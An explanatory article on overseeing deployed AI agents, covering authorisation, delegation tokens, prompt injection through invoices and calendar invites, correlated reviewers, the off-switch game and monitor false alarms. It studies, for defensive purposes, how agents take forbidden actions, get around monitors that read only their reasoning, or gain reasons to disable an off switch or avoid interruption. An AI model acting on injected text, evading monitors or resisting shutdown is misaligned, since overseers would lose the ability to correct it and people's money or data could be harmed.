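# Overseeing deployed AI systems: monitoring, authorisation and human intervention as research problems

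## What it means to oversee a deployed AI system

Overseeing a deployed AI system means monitoring it while it runs, deciding who may use it and what it may access, and making sure people can stop or correct it. A system is deployed when it is put to use, whether by customers or inside the company that built it. Much of this work resembles what firms already do with staff and ordinary software, such as issuing passwords, setting spending limits, keeping accounts and occasionally reversing payments. It has become a research subject because AI systems increasingly take actions as well as answer questions. For example, a system with access to a company's bank account can send money to a stranger if it gets a supplier's bank details wrong, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake only gives a wrong answer.

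### Running an agent and training one

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and starts again. For example, an agent that pays a company's supplier invoices opens an invoice, looks up the matching order, drafts a payment, reads the bank's reply and goes on to the next invoice.

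Three pieces of software produce this behaviour. A language model does the planning. A "harness" runs the loop, turning the model's text into actions and the results back into text. A "scaffold" adds tools, memory and outside services. Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the connecting code.

Before an agent is deployed, training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it plans and uses tools well, often by rewarding answers that a program can check. Once the agent is running, those numbers normally stay fixed while everything around them varies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) represents a working agent as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it acts on and U the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Delegation means passing some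 of one's own authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on to another. Training shapes M, but the company that deploys the agent largely determines the rest, so a capable model may have no authority while a weak one has access to a bank account.

A system's surroundings also change after release. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a company approved for reading a calendar and that later gains access to e-mail or payments. The agent can then take more kinds of action, even though nobody has shipped new code.

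### The parts of oversight

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. In this account, one or more people monitor the system and intervene when they judge it necessary, and oversight succeeds if harm becomes less likely and less severe. Oversight as a whole also includes the infrastructure these people depend on.

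Monitoring means continually comparing a system's behaviour with some standard. A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags problems. The reasoning is usually a chain of thought, the written reasoning a language model produces before it answers or acts. Access control means using technical measures to enforce who or what may reach a model, file, service or network. Permissioning means setting, granting, narrowing and withdrawing an agent's permissions to take particular actions. It usually follows least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its present task needs. The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the scope of access should change as the task changes, and that widening it should require a new decision.

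Human intervention covers correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case and sending a system back for retraining. A person can intervene before the system acts, through an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse an action. They can also intervene during a task if the system is interruptible, meaning that people can safely pause or stop it partway through. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it.

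"Authorisation" causes the most confusion of these terms. NIST's *authorization*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists more than a dozen definitions, and three matter here. The first is granting access privileges to a user or program, as when the company lets an accounts clerk use the invoice agent. The second is verifying that a requested action has approval, such as checking that the agent may pay a particular invoice. The third is a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to accept the risk, as when the finance director signs off the agent for live use. One kind of authorisation can be in place while another is missing. A clerk who is allowed to use the agent could ask it for a payment that nobody is allowed to make, and an agent that pays correctly could be running in a department that never obtained a sign-off.

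The 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), uses "control" broadly to mean the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. "AI control" also names a narrower line of research on safeguards meant to stay effective even if a system works against its operators. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) attributes such protocols to Greenblatt and colleagues (2023).

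### One payment, from request to reversal

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a test of office agents, includes a case in which an accounts-payable supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The supervisor's limit had long been 100,000, but according to a notice in the company's files, it is now 50,000.

The company's systems first have to authenticate each request, which means establishing which person and which running copy of which agent is making it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the simplest credential, a fixed secret key, works for anyone who holds it. If a thief has a supervisor's key, every later step runs correctly but treats the thief as the supervisor, so the permission check looks up the supervisor's limit and the log records the supervisor's name.

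The permission check determines whether this agent, acting for this supervisor, may make this payment today. In this case it may not, and only this check is likely to catch the problem. The supervisor and the invoice are both genuine, and the payment would look ordinary to a monitor designed to flag unusual ones. If prompted, the supervisor would approve the payment because they still believe the old limit applies.

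Zhao and Lin tested whether agents could make the check themselves. They removed an enforcement check from simulated company systems, so that forbidden actions would go through, and ran 12 models on 375 task variants. Across all kinds of task, models did no harm on 62.7% to 99.1% of forbidden requests, depending on the model. In a follow-up with six models, agents carried out a restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records plainly forbade it and in 10.3% when the deciding record was missing. Four privacy tasks account for most of that gap, and outside them it is too small to distinguish from zero, so it is weak evidence about invoices. The variation between models in the main test is reason enough to put the decision outside the model. Surapani and colleagues state the principle that "the model proposes" and a separate part of the system decides.

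Least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task needs, can also keep it from seeing policy changes. *MasDrift* (2026) includes a supplier-payment task in which each tool carries one of three labels. The agent may draft a batch of payments without approval, may issue them only after a person approves, and may not search the policy manual, which lies outside its task. An agent under those rules might never see a notice about a new limit, so some other component has to read it.

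In the paired version of Zhao and Lin's test, the notice takes effect later and the same request is permissible. That version is the one to follow from here on.

The monitor looks for problems that a rule about single payments misses. Suppose this is the fifth payment of 86,400 in a week to a supplier nobody had heard of a month ago. Each payment falls under the limit, so the permission check passes all five. How well the monitor does depends on what it can read. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that fails when checking a $45,000 invoice. The root cause is in its lookup of the payment procedure, and the agent cannot see the problem. It then reasons, plausibly, that the standard process applies because the amount is under $50,000. A monitor that reads only this chain of thought would probably let it pass, while one with its own copy of the current rules might catch it. Monitors also wrongly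 flag some harmless actions, and the share they flag is called the false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a company with 2,000 harmless invoices a month has to clear 20 of them by hand.

The approval prompt is used to establish something different, whether someone responsible wants this payment made. The goods may have arrived broken, and the supplier may have promised by telephone to send a new invoice. If only the purchasing manager knows about that promise, checking the records won't reveal it. Companies have long separated duties so that whoever starts a payment cannot also approve it, and Reid and colleagues apply this practice to agents. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol with no track record, illustrates how payment authority might be divided. The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established supplier by itself. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs approval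 from two people, which covers only that transaction and doesn't change the agent's standing limits.

An approval prompt helps only if the person can tell what they are agreeing to. Surapani and colleagues compare a bare "allow this action?" with the "confused deputy", a long-known security problem in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. They propose that the prompt show the amount, the recipient, the documents that led to the request and the limits of the agent's mandate. They also concede that nobody has settled how often to ask, since people approve frequent prompts mechanically, but infrequent ones may come after an irreversible step.

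The system must execute exactly what people approved, and only once. If the connection to the bank drops and the agent tries again, 172,800 may leave the account even though every earlier check passed. The *Provable Authority* design guards against this with a digital fingerprint of the transaction and a credential that works only once. The agent never gets unrestricted access to the bank account.

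Weeks later, an auditor can use the log to find out what happened and on whose authority. Without it, the company may recover the money and still not know which rule allowed the payment. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. That is only one survey, but the gap it describes is plausible, since a record can contain a valid credential without identifying a person. They want logs that the agent cannot alter, because an attacker who takes over the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Even in a perfect log, a signature proves only that somebody's key approved the task, not that the person intended this particular payment.

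The last element is reversal, meaning whether the company can undo the payment and stop the ones queued behind it. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which limit the damage once a failure is under way. An agent halted in mid-batch may leave invoices marked as paid when the bank never received the payment instructions, so a safe stop includes correcting the accounts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets out two relevant requirements. First, people and monitors must be able to detect problems and intervene faster than the system acts, or the system must slow down or hold back its outputs. Second, the deployment must never come to depend on the agent in a way that blocks a shutdown. If the ordinary stop fails, the company can use cruder means, such as cutting the network connection or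 revoking credentials, but these don't recover money that has already been sent.

### Whether oversight is a problem of its own

Whether oversight is a separate area of research matters to funders. If oversight is needed only when builders have done their job badly, the money should go to the builders. If it is a separate area, funders can ask how tractable it is, meaning how far a given amount of money and time would advance it.

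Overseeing a deployed system can be treated as a separate problem because the right decision on a payment can depend on facts that were unavailable during training. In Zhao and Lin's pair of cases, the request is the same, but the right answer depends on the date of a notice, which no training run could have contained. The system's surroundings also raise design questions, including where to place checks. Surapani and colleagues trace one forbidden e-mail through several possible checkpoints and get different results. If the same analysis is applied to invoices, a check at the bank has access to a valid credential and an amount, but not to the document that supplied the account number. A check beside the agent has access to the document, but another program may bypass it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single position provides both the necessary information and the power to block,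 a difficulty that a better model does not remove.

Effective oversight also depends on the people doing it. Gaube and colleagues count training, motivation, working time and clear responsibilities among its conditions, and warn against arrangements that make a person answerable for harm without the means to prevent it. Zhu and Cai point out that the presence of a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control. Experience of managing human staff applies only partly to AI agents, because agents act faster than a reviewer can follow, every copy of an agent shares the same flaws, and, as Reid and colleagues observe, the threat of dismissal has no effect on them.

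One reason not to draw a sharp line between building a system and overseeing it is that a better-behaved system needs less oversight. In Zhao and Lin's main test, the weakest model took forbidden actions in 37.3% of the runs that offered the chance, and the two best did so in 0.9%. Changing the model alone cut the work left for other safeguards about fortyfold. However, those two models also left 11.6% and 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished, which someone else must finish. Building and overseeing also overlap in time. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which makes control after deployment one of four areas of safety research, argues that early design choices become locked in and that the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink sharply after release. Gaube and colleagues include retraining among the forms of intervention.

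The invoice example suggests that the line is blurred in some places and fairly firm in others. If the agent is more careful, the monitor has less to flag and the finance manager has fewer doubtful payments to refuse. But a more careful agent does not solve the problem of a stolen key, a log with no names in it, or a bank transfer that cannot be reversed.

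## What theory says about permissions, reviewers and off switches

Permission checks, second reviewers and off switches all have simple mathematical models. None of these models describes a whole company or AI system, but each shows the assumptions a safeguard relies on. Sometimes a modest change in those assumptions removes most of the protection.

### Whether a permission can leak

An access matrix is a table of permissions. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user, a program or an agent. Each column stands for an object, such as a file or a bank account, and each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. In the invoice example, the cell where the agent's row meets the payment service's column might contain "draft" but not "issue". Subjects also appear as columns, because one program can have rights over another.

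Least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, means that these cells contain only the permissions the task needs. Surapani and colleagues pair it with complete mediation, the rule that the system checks every access at the moment of use rather than relying on a check at login. For agents, they apply least privilege at several levels, including the tools the agent can see, the recipient or amount a call may contain and the permissions a sub-agent inherits. A cell that reads "may send e-mail" grants too much authority if the agent only needs to write to one colleague.

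Checking a fixed table is easy, but rules that let subjects change the table make it difficult. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives a formal model of such rules. Its protection system has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a short list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands contain no loops, and subjects can run them in any order.

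In one example, two processes called Sam and Joe start with no rights. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and so owns both. An owner may give others the right to read, write or execute a file, but not ownership. Sam gives Joe the right to execute Code and to read Data. These four commands have put rights into four cells.

The safety question is whether, from a given starting table, some sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacks it. Harrison and colleagues call such an addition a leak. Some leaks are intentional, as when Sam lets Joe read Data, so in practice the question concerns subjects the designer does not trust. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every protection system.

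*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof. It builds a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on that square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and internal state, and ownership links each square to its neighbour. One command reproduces one step of the computation by testing a few rights and changing a few others. A special right appears only if the machine halts, so a procedure that could always predict leaks could also always predict whether a program halts. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

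It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe, and such proofs can be short. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) describes a system in which Alice owns a file and nobody starts with the right to read it. The only command that grants this right requires the person granting it to have it already, so nobody can ever get it.

Algorithms also exist for whole classes of systems. One is the class of "mono-operational" systems, in which every command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li confirm that finding leaks in these systems is NP-complete, which means roughly that any leak has a short demonstration, but no known method finds such demonstrations quickly in every case. Harrison and colleagues concede that the class is not very realistic. In their own example, creating a file and recording its owner already takes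 two operations. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more encouraging case in the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. They described a specific system whose security is decidable in time proportional to its size. The question is undecidable in general even for monotonic systems, in which nobody can withdraw a right or destroy an object, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

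Tripunitara and Li also found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of which had spread to several textbooks. The original proof for mono-operational systems ignored deletions, on the assumption that removing rights could never contribute to a leak. But it can under the paper's own definition, which counts a leak whenever a right enters a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand. For example, withdrawing an accountant's access on Friday and restoring it on Monday counts as a leak. They repaired the proof and proposed comparing each cell with the starting table rather than with its state just before the change. The general question is still undecidable under that definition.

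None of this is a problem for an AI agent with a fixed list of tools and no power to grant access, because an administrator can read the agent's row. The problem becomes hard when agents can create sub-agents, connect new tools and pass on access. Surapani and colleagues discuss agents that install software packages or register new tool servers on their own. One remedy is to let only an outside administrator add subjects and objects. Between additions, the table then has a finite number of possible states, and a program could in principle check them all. That number grows very quickly with the size of the table, so in practice the designer also needs simple rules for passing on rights.

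The matrix also omits what a subject can learn by combining permissions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant with access to a calendar, location history, e-mail and contacts, which can infer relationships that no single source discloses. Each permission in the matrix may be justified even when the combined access is excessive. They found no mechanism that limits this accumulation based on the original task.

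### Authority used on someone else's behalf

Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988 when describing a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where it wrote its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the file that held the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. The access matrix was set exactly as the administrators intended. The compiler had authority from both its own position and the user's request, and it had no way to determine which should apply to that file.

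Surapani and colleagues give an example of the same failure. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance sub-agent without recording that the original task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

An agent is more exposed than the compiler because the user's instruction, the company's policy and a stranger's message all reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to separate instructions from material it should only read. Developers can train models to give some sources precedence over others, which reduces the failure rate but doesn't eliminate it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable for the quality of a text but not for irreversible actions, since an attacker can try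 again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

They therefore want a check that doesn't depend on recognising the text as malicious. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and the system grants permission only to read the calendar. One invitation contains a request for salary data. The system blocks both looking up the data and e-mailing it, because neither was permitted. As a general rule, they propose that an agent that has read untrusted text should need new authorisation before it writes or sends anything.

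That rule works better for summarising a calendar than for paying invoices. An agent that pays suppliers has to act on documents from outsiders, and the account number on an invoice is the kind of untrusted text the rule covers. The company can still check the number against its own supplier records, which the sender of the invoice cannot edit. It has no such records for a new supplier, so someone has to confirm the details another way.

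#### Delegation that narrows at each step

Suppose a user gives an agent a set of permissions S₀, the agent gives a sub-agent S₁, and the sub-agent gives another S₂. If each set is contained in the one before it (S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀), no agent can exceed the original grant, whatever text it reads. Surapani and colleagues call this monotonic attenuation. For example, a user might let an agent read the March invoices and draft payments, and the agent might give a sub-agent only the right to read the invoices. A confused sub-agent could then write a misleading summary, but it could not draft a payment.

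Capability systems can enforce this. They represent authority as an unforgeable reference, and whoever holds it can pass on a narrower version but not a broader one. This keeps every action within S₀ but cannot establish that S₀ was what the user wanted. It also requires the service at the end of the chain to understand the restrictions. A bank cannot enforce a restriction such as "only for the March accounts" if its software has no field for it.

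Much existing software delegates through OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets one service use another on a person's behalf. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller approves the connection, and the calendar receives a token, a digital pass that the airline accepts for certain kinds of request, called scopes. Surapani and colleagues point out that a typical scope, such as permission to send e-mail, does not specify the recipient, content or task, and does not lapse when the task is finished. Newer extensions can describe a single transaction in detail, but there is no shared vocabulary for describing tasks.

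South and colleagues propose to extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login system built on it, with credentials for agents. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there. Three tokens then describe the relationship:

- The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act. It can set limits on scope, and it should give an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it.

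A service verifies all three before granting access, so it can distinguish a person from an agent acting for that person. In a hypothetical example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal supplies a video assessment, which the text-only agent cannot process, and the agent produces a diagnosis without it. A token listing the agent's limitations would have let the portal ask for human review.

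Deciding what to write in the scope field is harder. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping ("draft a financial report") from resource scoping (these folders, this database). They recommend basing enforcement on resources, because a company can list its folders but can hardly list every action that might contribute to a report. In their proposal, a user would describe the limits in ordinary language, a model would translate them into a formal rule, and the user would check the result. Surapani and colleagues consider this circular, because the model may be writing the rule that governs it, and a manipulated prompt could then widen the agent's authority before any check applies. The user's review is the safeguard against that, but only trials with real users can establish how carefully people do it. South and colleagues do not evaluate their design, and they leave the reliability of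 the translation to future work.

#### Withdrawing authority in the middle of a task

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorising agents' actions and rate three designs against them. The first combines OAuth 2.1 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a specification for connecting models to tools. The second is Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform. The third is an illustrative workflow in which one company's agent hands work to another's.

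| Requirement | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each action back through the chain of delegation | Partial | Substantial | None |
| State delegated authority explicitly | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrow authority at each step | None | None | None |
| Limit what an agent learns by combining sources | None | None | None |
| Let authority expire and let people withdraw it | Substantial | Substantial | None |
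| Check each action outside the model | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keep tamper-resistant records that identify people | Partial | Substantial | None |

The reviewers based these ratings on published documents, not on tests. The row for narrowing is empty, in Amazon's case because a collaborating agent works under a role's permissions rather than a reduced set of those the user delegated.

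The "substantial" ratings for expiry and withdrawal need qualification, because they rest mainly on credentials with short lifetimes. These credentials expire at a set time, which may not be when somebody finishes the task or changes their mind. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Earlier queries should succeed, and a query at minute 50 should fail. The system also has to deal with a query already running when the withdrawal arrives, and with an agent that has kept a copy of its credential.

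If the database checks only the expiry time, the agent in this test keeps its access for another 15 minutes. Five-minute credentials cut the delay to at most five minutes, but they have to be renewed twelve times an hour. The database could instead check every query with the issuer. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full policy check may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, 300 calls would add 30 seconds to a task, which matters little for paying invoices but a lot for a service that has to respond instantly. Checking every query also makes the agent's work depend on the issuer, so someone has to decide in advance whether work stops when the issuer is offline.

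Withdrawing an agent's authority is harder when it has sub-agents, because the withdrawal should also cancel whatever authority the agent passed on, along with pending calls and stored data. Surapani and colleagues describe this problem as unresolved, and they found no standard way for one organisation to notify another of a withdrawal.

### Two reviewers who miss the same things

To catch bad payments, a company might have two reviewers check every payment and let either one block it. Suppose each reviewer misses a share p of the bad payments. If their misses are independent, a share p² gets past both. With p = 5%, that is 0.25%, or one bad payment in 400.

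Reviewers' misses are often related, because some bad payments are harder to spot than others. The correlation r measures how far the misses coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. To derive the effect, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. Each reviewer's score then has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation is the covariance of the two scores divided by that variance:

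r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 5% and r = 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.25% + 2.375%, or about 2.6%, of bad payments. Out of 1,000 bad payments, about 26 get through, compared with two or three if the reviewers were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint misses of independent reviewers, from 0.25% to about 0.7%. Once the first reviewer has missed a payment, the chance that the second also misses it is p + r(1 − p), which is 52.5% in this example. The second reviewer, who catches 95% of bad payments overall, therefore catches fewer than half of those the first missed.

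AI reviewers' mistakes are likely to be correlated, for several reasons. Two copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may share gaps in knowledge and habits of judgement. Shared evidence can matter as much as shared training. Two monitors that read only the paying agent's chain of thought may both approve a bad payment, however differently their developers trained them. The formula shows how much this correlation matters, but experiments have to supply the values of p and r.

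Adding a weaker reviewer with different blind spots can therefore reduce misses more than adding a second strong one. Suppose the weaker reviewer misses half of all bad payments, but its misses are independent of the first reviewer's. Together they miss 5% × 50% = 2.5%, slightly less than the 2.6% missed by two strong reviewers with a correlation of 0.5. This is an argument for combining a language model with a plain program that compares bank details with the supplier file.

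Adding more reviewers of the same kind may help very little, though how little depends on more than r. In one simple model, a fixed share of bad payments is undetectable to every reviewer, and the reviewers' errors on the rest are independent. To match p = 5% and r = 0.5, about 2.56% of bad payments must be undetectable and each reviewer must miss 2.5% of the rest. Two reviewers together then miss 2.63% of bad payments, three miss 2.57%, and a hundred would still miss 2.56%.

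Measuring r takes a large test. Suppose a company runs both reviewers on 100 payments it knows are bad, and exactly one gets past both. With p = 5%, that result has a probability of about 20% if the reviewers are independent and about 19% if their correlation is 0.5, so it gives the company almost no evidence about which is true. The estimate also applies only to payments like those in the test. A fraudster who looks for payments that get past one reviewer will find that many of them also get past the other.

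The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If it has the same false-positive rate as the first and their false alarms are unrelated, the company has to clear almost twice as many harmless invoices by hand as it would with one reviewer. Correlated reviewers flag some of the same harmless invoices, so they create less extra work but also provide less protection.

### The off-switch game

Permission checks and reviewers act on an agent from outside. Surapani and colleagues observe that authorisation research assumes an agent stays within the limits the system enforces, while AI safety researchers also study agents that might comply only when someone is watching. The two groups have mostly worked separately. The off-switch game addresses the safety researchers' concern by modelling when an agent would have a reason to leave its own off switch working.

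*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that could take some action and a person who could switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. It aims to maximise the value of the outcome to the person, but it is uncertain what that value is.

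Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for a person who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting yields 4 more than acting at once, which is the average harm the person prevents.

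Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. Let U be the action's value to the person. If the person decides correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0) }

The two terms are the average benefit from good outcomes and the average harm from bad ones, here 6 and 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both kinds of outcome. The paper compares this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The argument only works if the switch carries information. If it went off at random, waiting could not be better than the better of the other two options.

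People also make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which exceeds the 2 from acting at once only if e is below 0.4. Waiting is therefore still better if the person is wrong 30% of the time, but not if they are wrong half the time.

The same calculation works for other levels of confidence. If the action is good with probability q, and q is at least one half, acting yields 10(2q − 1) and waiting yields 10(q − e). Waiting is better if e is less than 1 − q, that is, if the person errs less often than the robot expects its action to be bad. A robot that is 99% confident should therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler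 to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Real errors are not equally likely in every case. In their fuller model, people err mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting becomes:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action of value U go ahead, and its slope π′ is how strongly the person's decision responds to U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the person when it is uncertain about U and the person is good at telling good actions from bad ones, and less reason when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that these assumptions about beliefs and errors are typically unrealistic. It extends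 the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A more informative approval prompt should reduce e, which in this model also strengthens the agent's reason to ask. Making the agent less certain has a similar effect. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified waited more readily, but it produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

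#### Objections about wrongly specified goals

The theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty is about the right things. Suppose designers built an invoice agent to value payments only by whether suppliers get their money on time, and forgot about fraud. The agent might then be 99% confident in a payment that really has a 40% chance of being harmful. If the finance manager errs 5% of the time, the agent will act without waiting for the manager, because 5% is more than the 1% chance it gives to being wrong itself. The agent has applied the model correctly, but acting yields 2 on average, and waiting for the manager would have yielded 5.5.

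*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018), cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), makes this kind of objection. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave wrongly specified models to future work, though they warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Its vulnerability to wrong models seems the most serious weakness of the approach, because an off switch is needed most when the designers have made a mistake, and the same mistake can remove the agent's reason to allow the shutdown.

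Another objection concerns an agent that has already learned what it can about people's wishes. An article on the website Arbital calls this the "problem of fully updated deference". Waiting for a person's decision is useful to the agent because of what the decision reveals. If the agent has seen so much evidence that one more decision would not change its estimate, it gains nothing by waiting, even if the estimate is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal. If other sources were available, a robot might disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

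The game also covers only a single decision by an agent that calculates expected value for a person. Language-model agents do not normally contain an explicit probability distribution over what their users want, so the result is more useful for designing agents than for predicting how a deployed agent will respond to a stop button.

#### Interruptions that do not distort learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their work with Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 study of safe interruptibility. Safe interruptibility means that interruptions do not change what an agent eventually learns to do, so it is a narrower property than interruptibility.

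The risk comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Suppose an agent can take two routes through a task. Route A leads to a point where the best next step earns 10, but supervisors stop the agent there half the time, and then it earns 0. Route B always earns 6. A method that learns from the steps the agent actually takes values route A at 5, so the agent comes to prefer B. The supervisors meant only to stop some runs, but they also taught the agent to avoid the place where they stop it.

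An "off-policy" method values a route by the best available next step, even if the agent took a different one. It gives route A its full value of 10 because it treats the stop as imposed from outside, not as a consequence of choosing A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that such methods can learn the best policy for the given reward as though nobody had interfered, provided the interruptions stay within certain frequency limits. The agent still has to complete enough runs to discover what route A is worth.

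Safe interruptibility removes one reason for an agent to avoid interruption, but it does not correct a badly chosen reward, which the agent will learn to pursue just as efficiently. It also matters only while the agent is learning, and a deployed model normally doesn't learn from being stopped. The incentive to avoid interruption returns if the company later trains a new version on its records and scores every run that a supervisor halted as a failure.

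## Experiments with automated monitors

The formula for two reviewers uses the share of bad payments that each one misses, which can only be measured by experiment. Since 2025, researchers have tested what a monitor gains from reading more of a system's activity, how many false alarms it raises and how much computing it needs.

### What monitors read and how researchers score them

A monitor for the invoice agent could read up to five kinds of material. The inputs are the clerk's request and the invoices, and the outputs are the messages the agent sends back. The actions are the agent's tool calls, such as drafting a payment. A monitor usually reads these calls together with the tools' replies. It could also read the agent's chain of thought and its activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word).

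Researchers score a monitor on its false-positive rate and on its catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions it flags. Most monitors give each case a score and raise an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither rate is informative without the other. Researchers also measure delay and computing cost, which they often express as a percentage of the cost of running the monitored model.

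How much a monitor delays a system depends on whether the system waits for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the most capable model the company had released at the time, describes a monitor that runs alongside an agent and can pause a conversation. The agent works at full speed, but OpenAI concedes that the agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes. For some higher-risk uses, a different monitor reads the model's activations and holds back only answers that look dangerous until a separate check clears them.

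### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each takes about 84 hours, a day's work for ten or eleven people.

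A better catch rate would barely change this, because a monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would still raise about 1,010 alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 100,000.

OpenAI grades its monitor's flags from 0 to 4, where 4 means that a harmful action is part of a broader plan. Every level-4 flag so far has been a false alarm, except for synthetic cases built to test the monitor.

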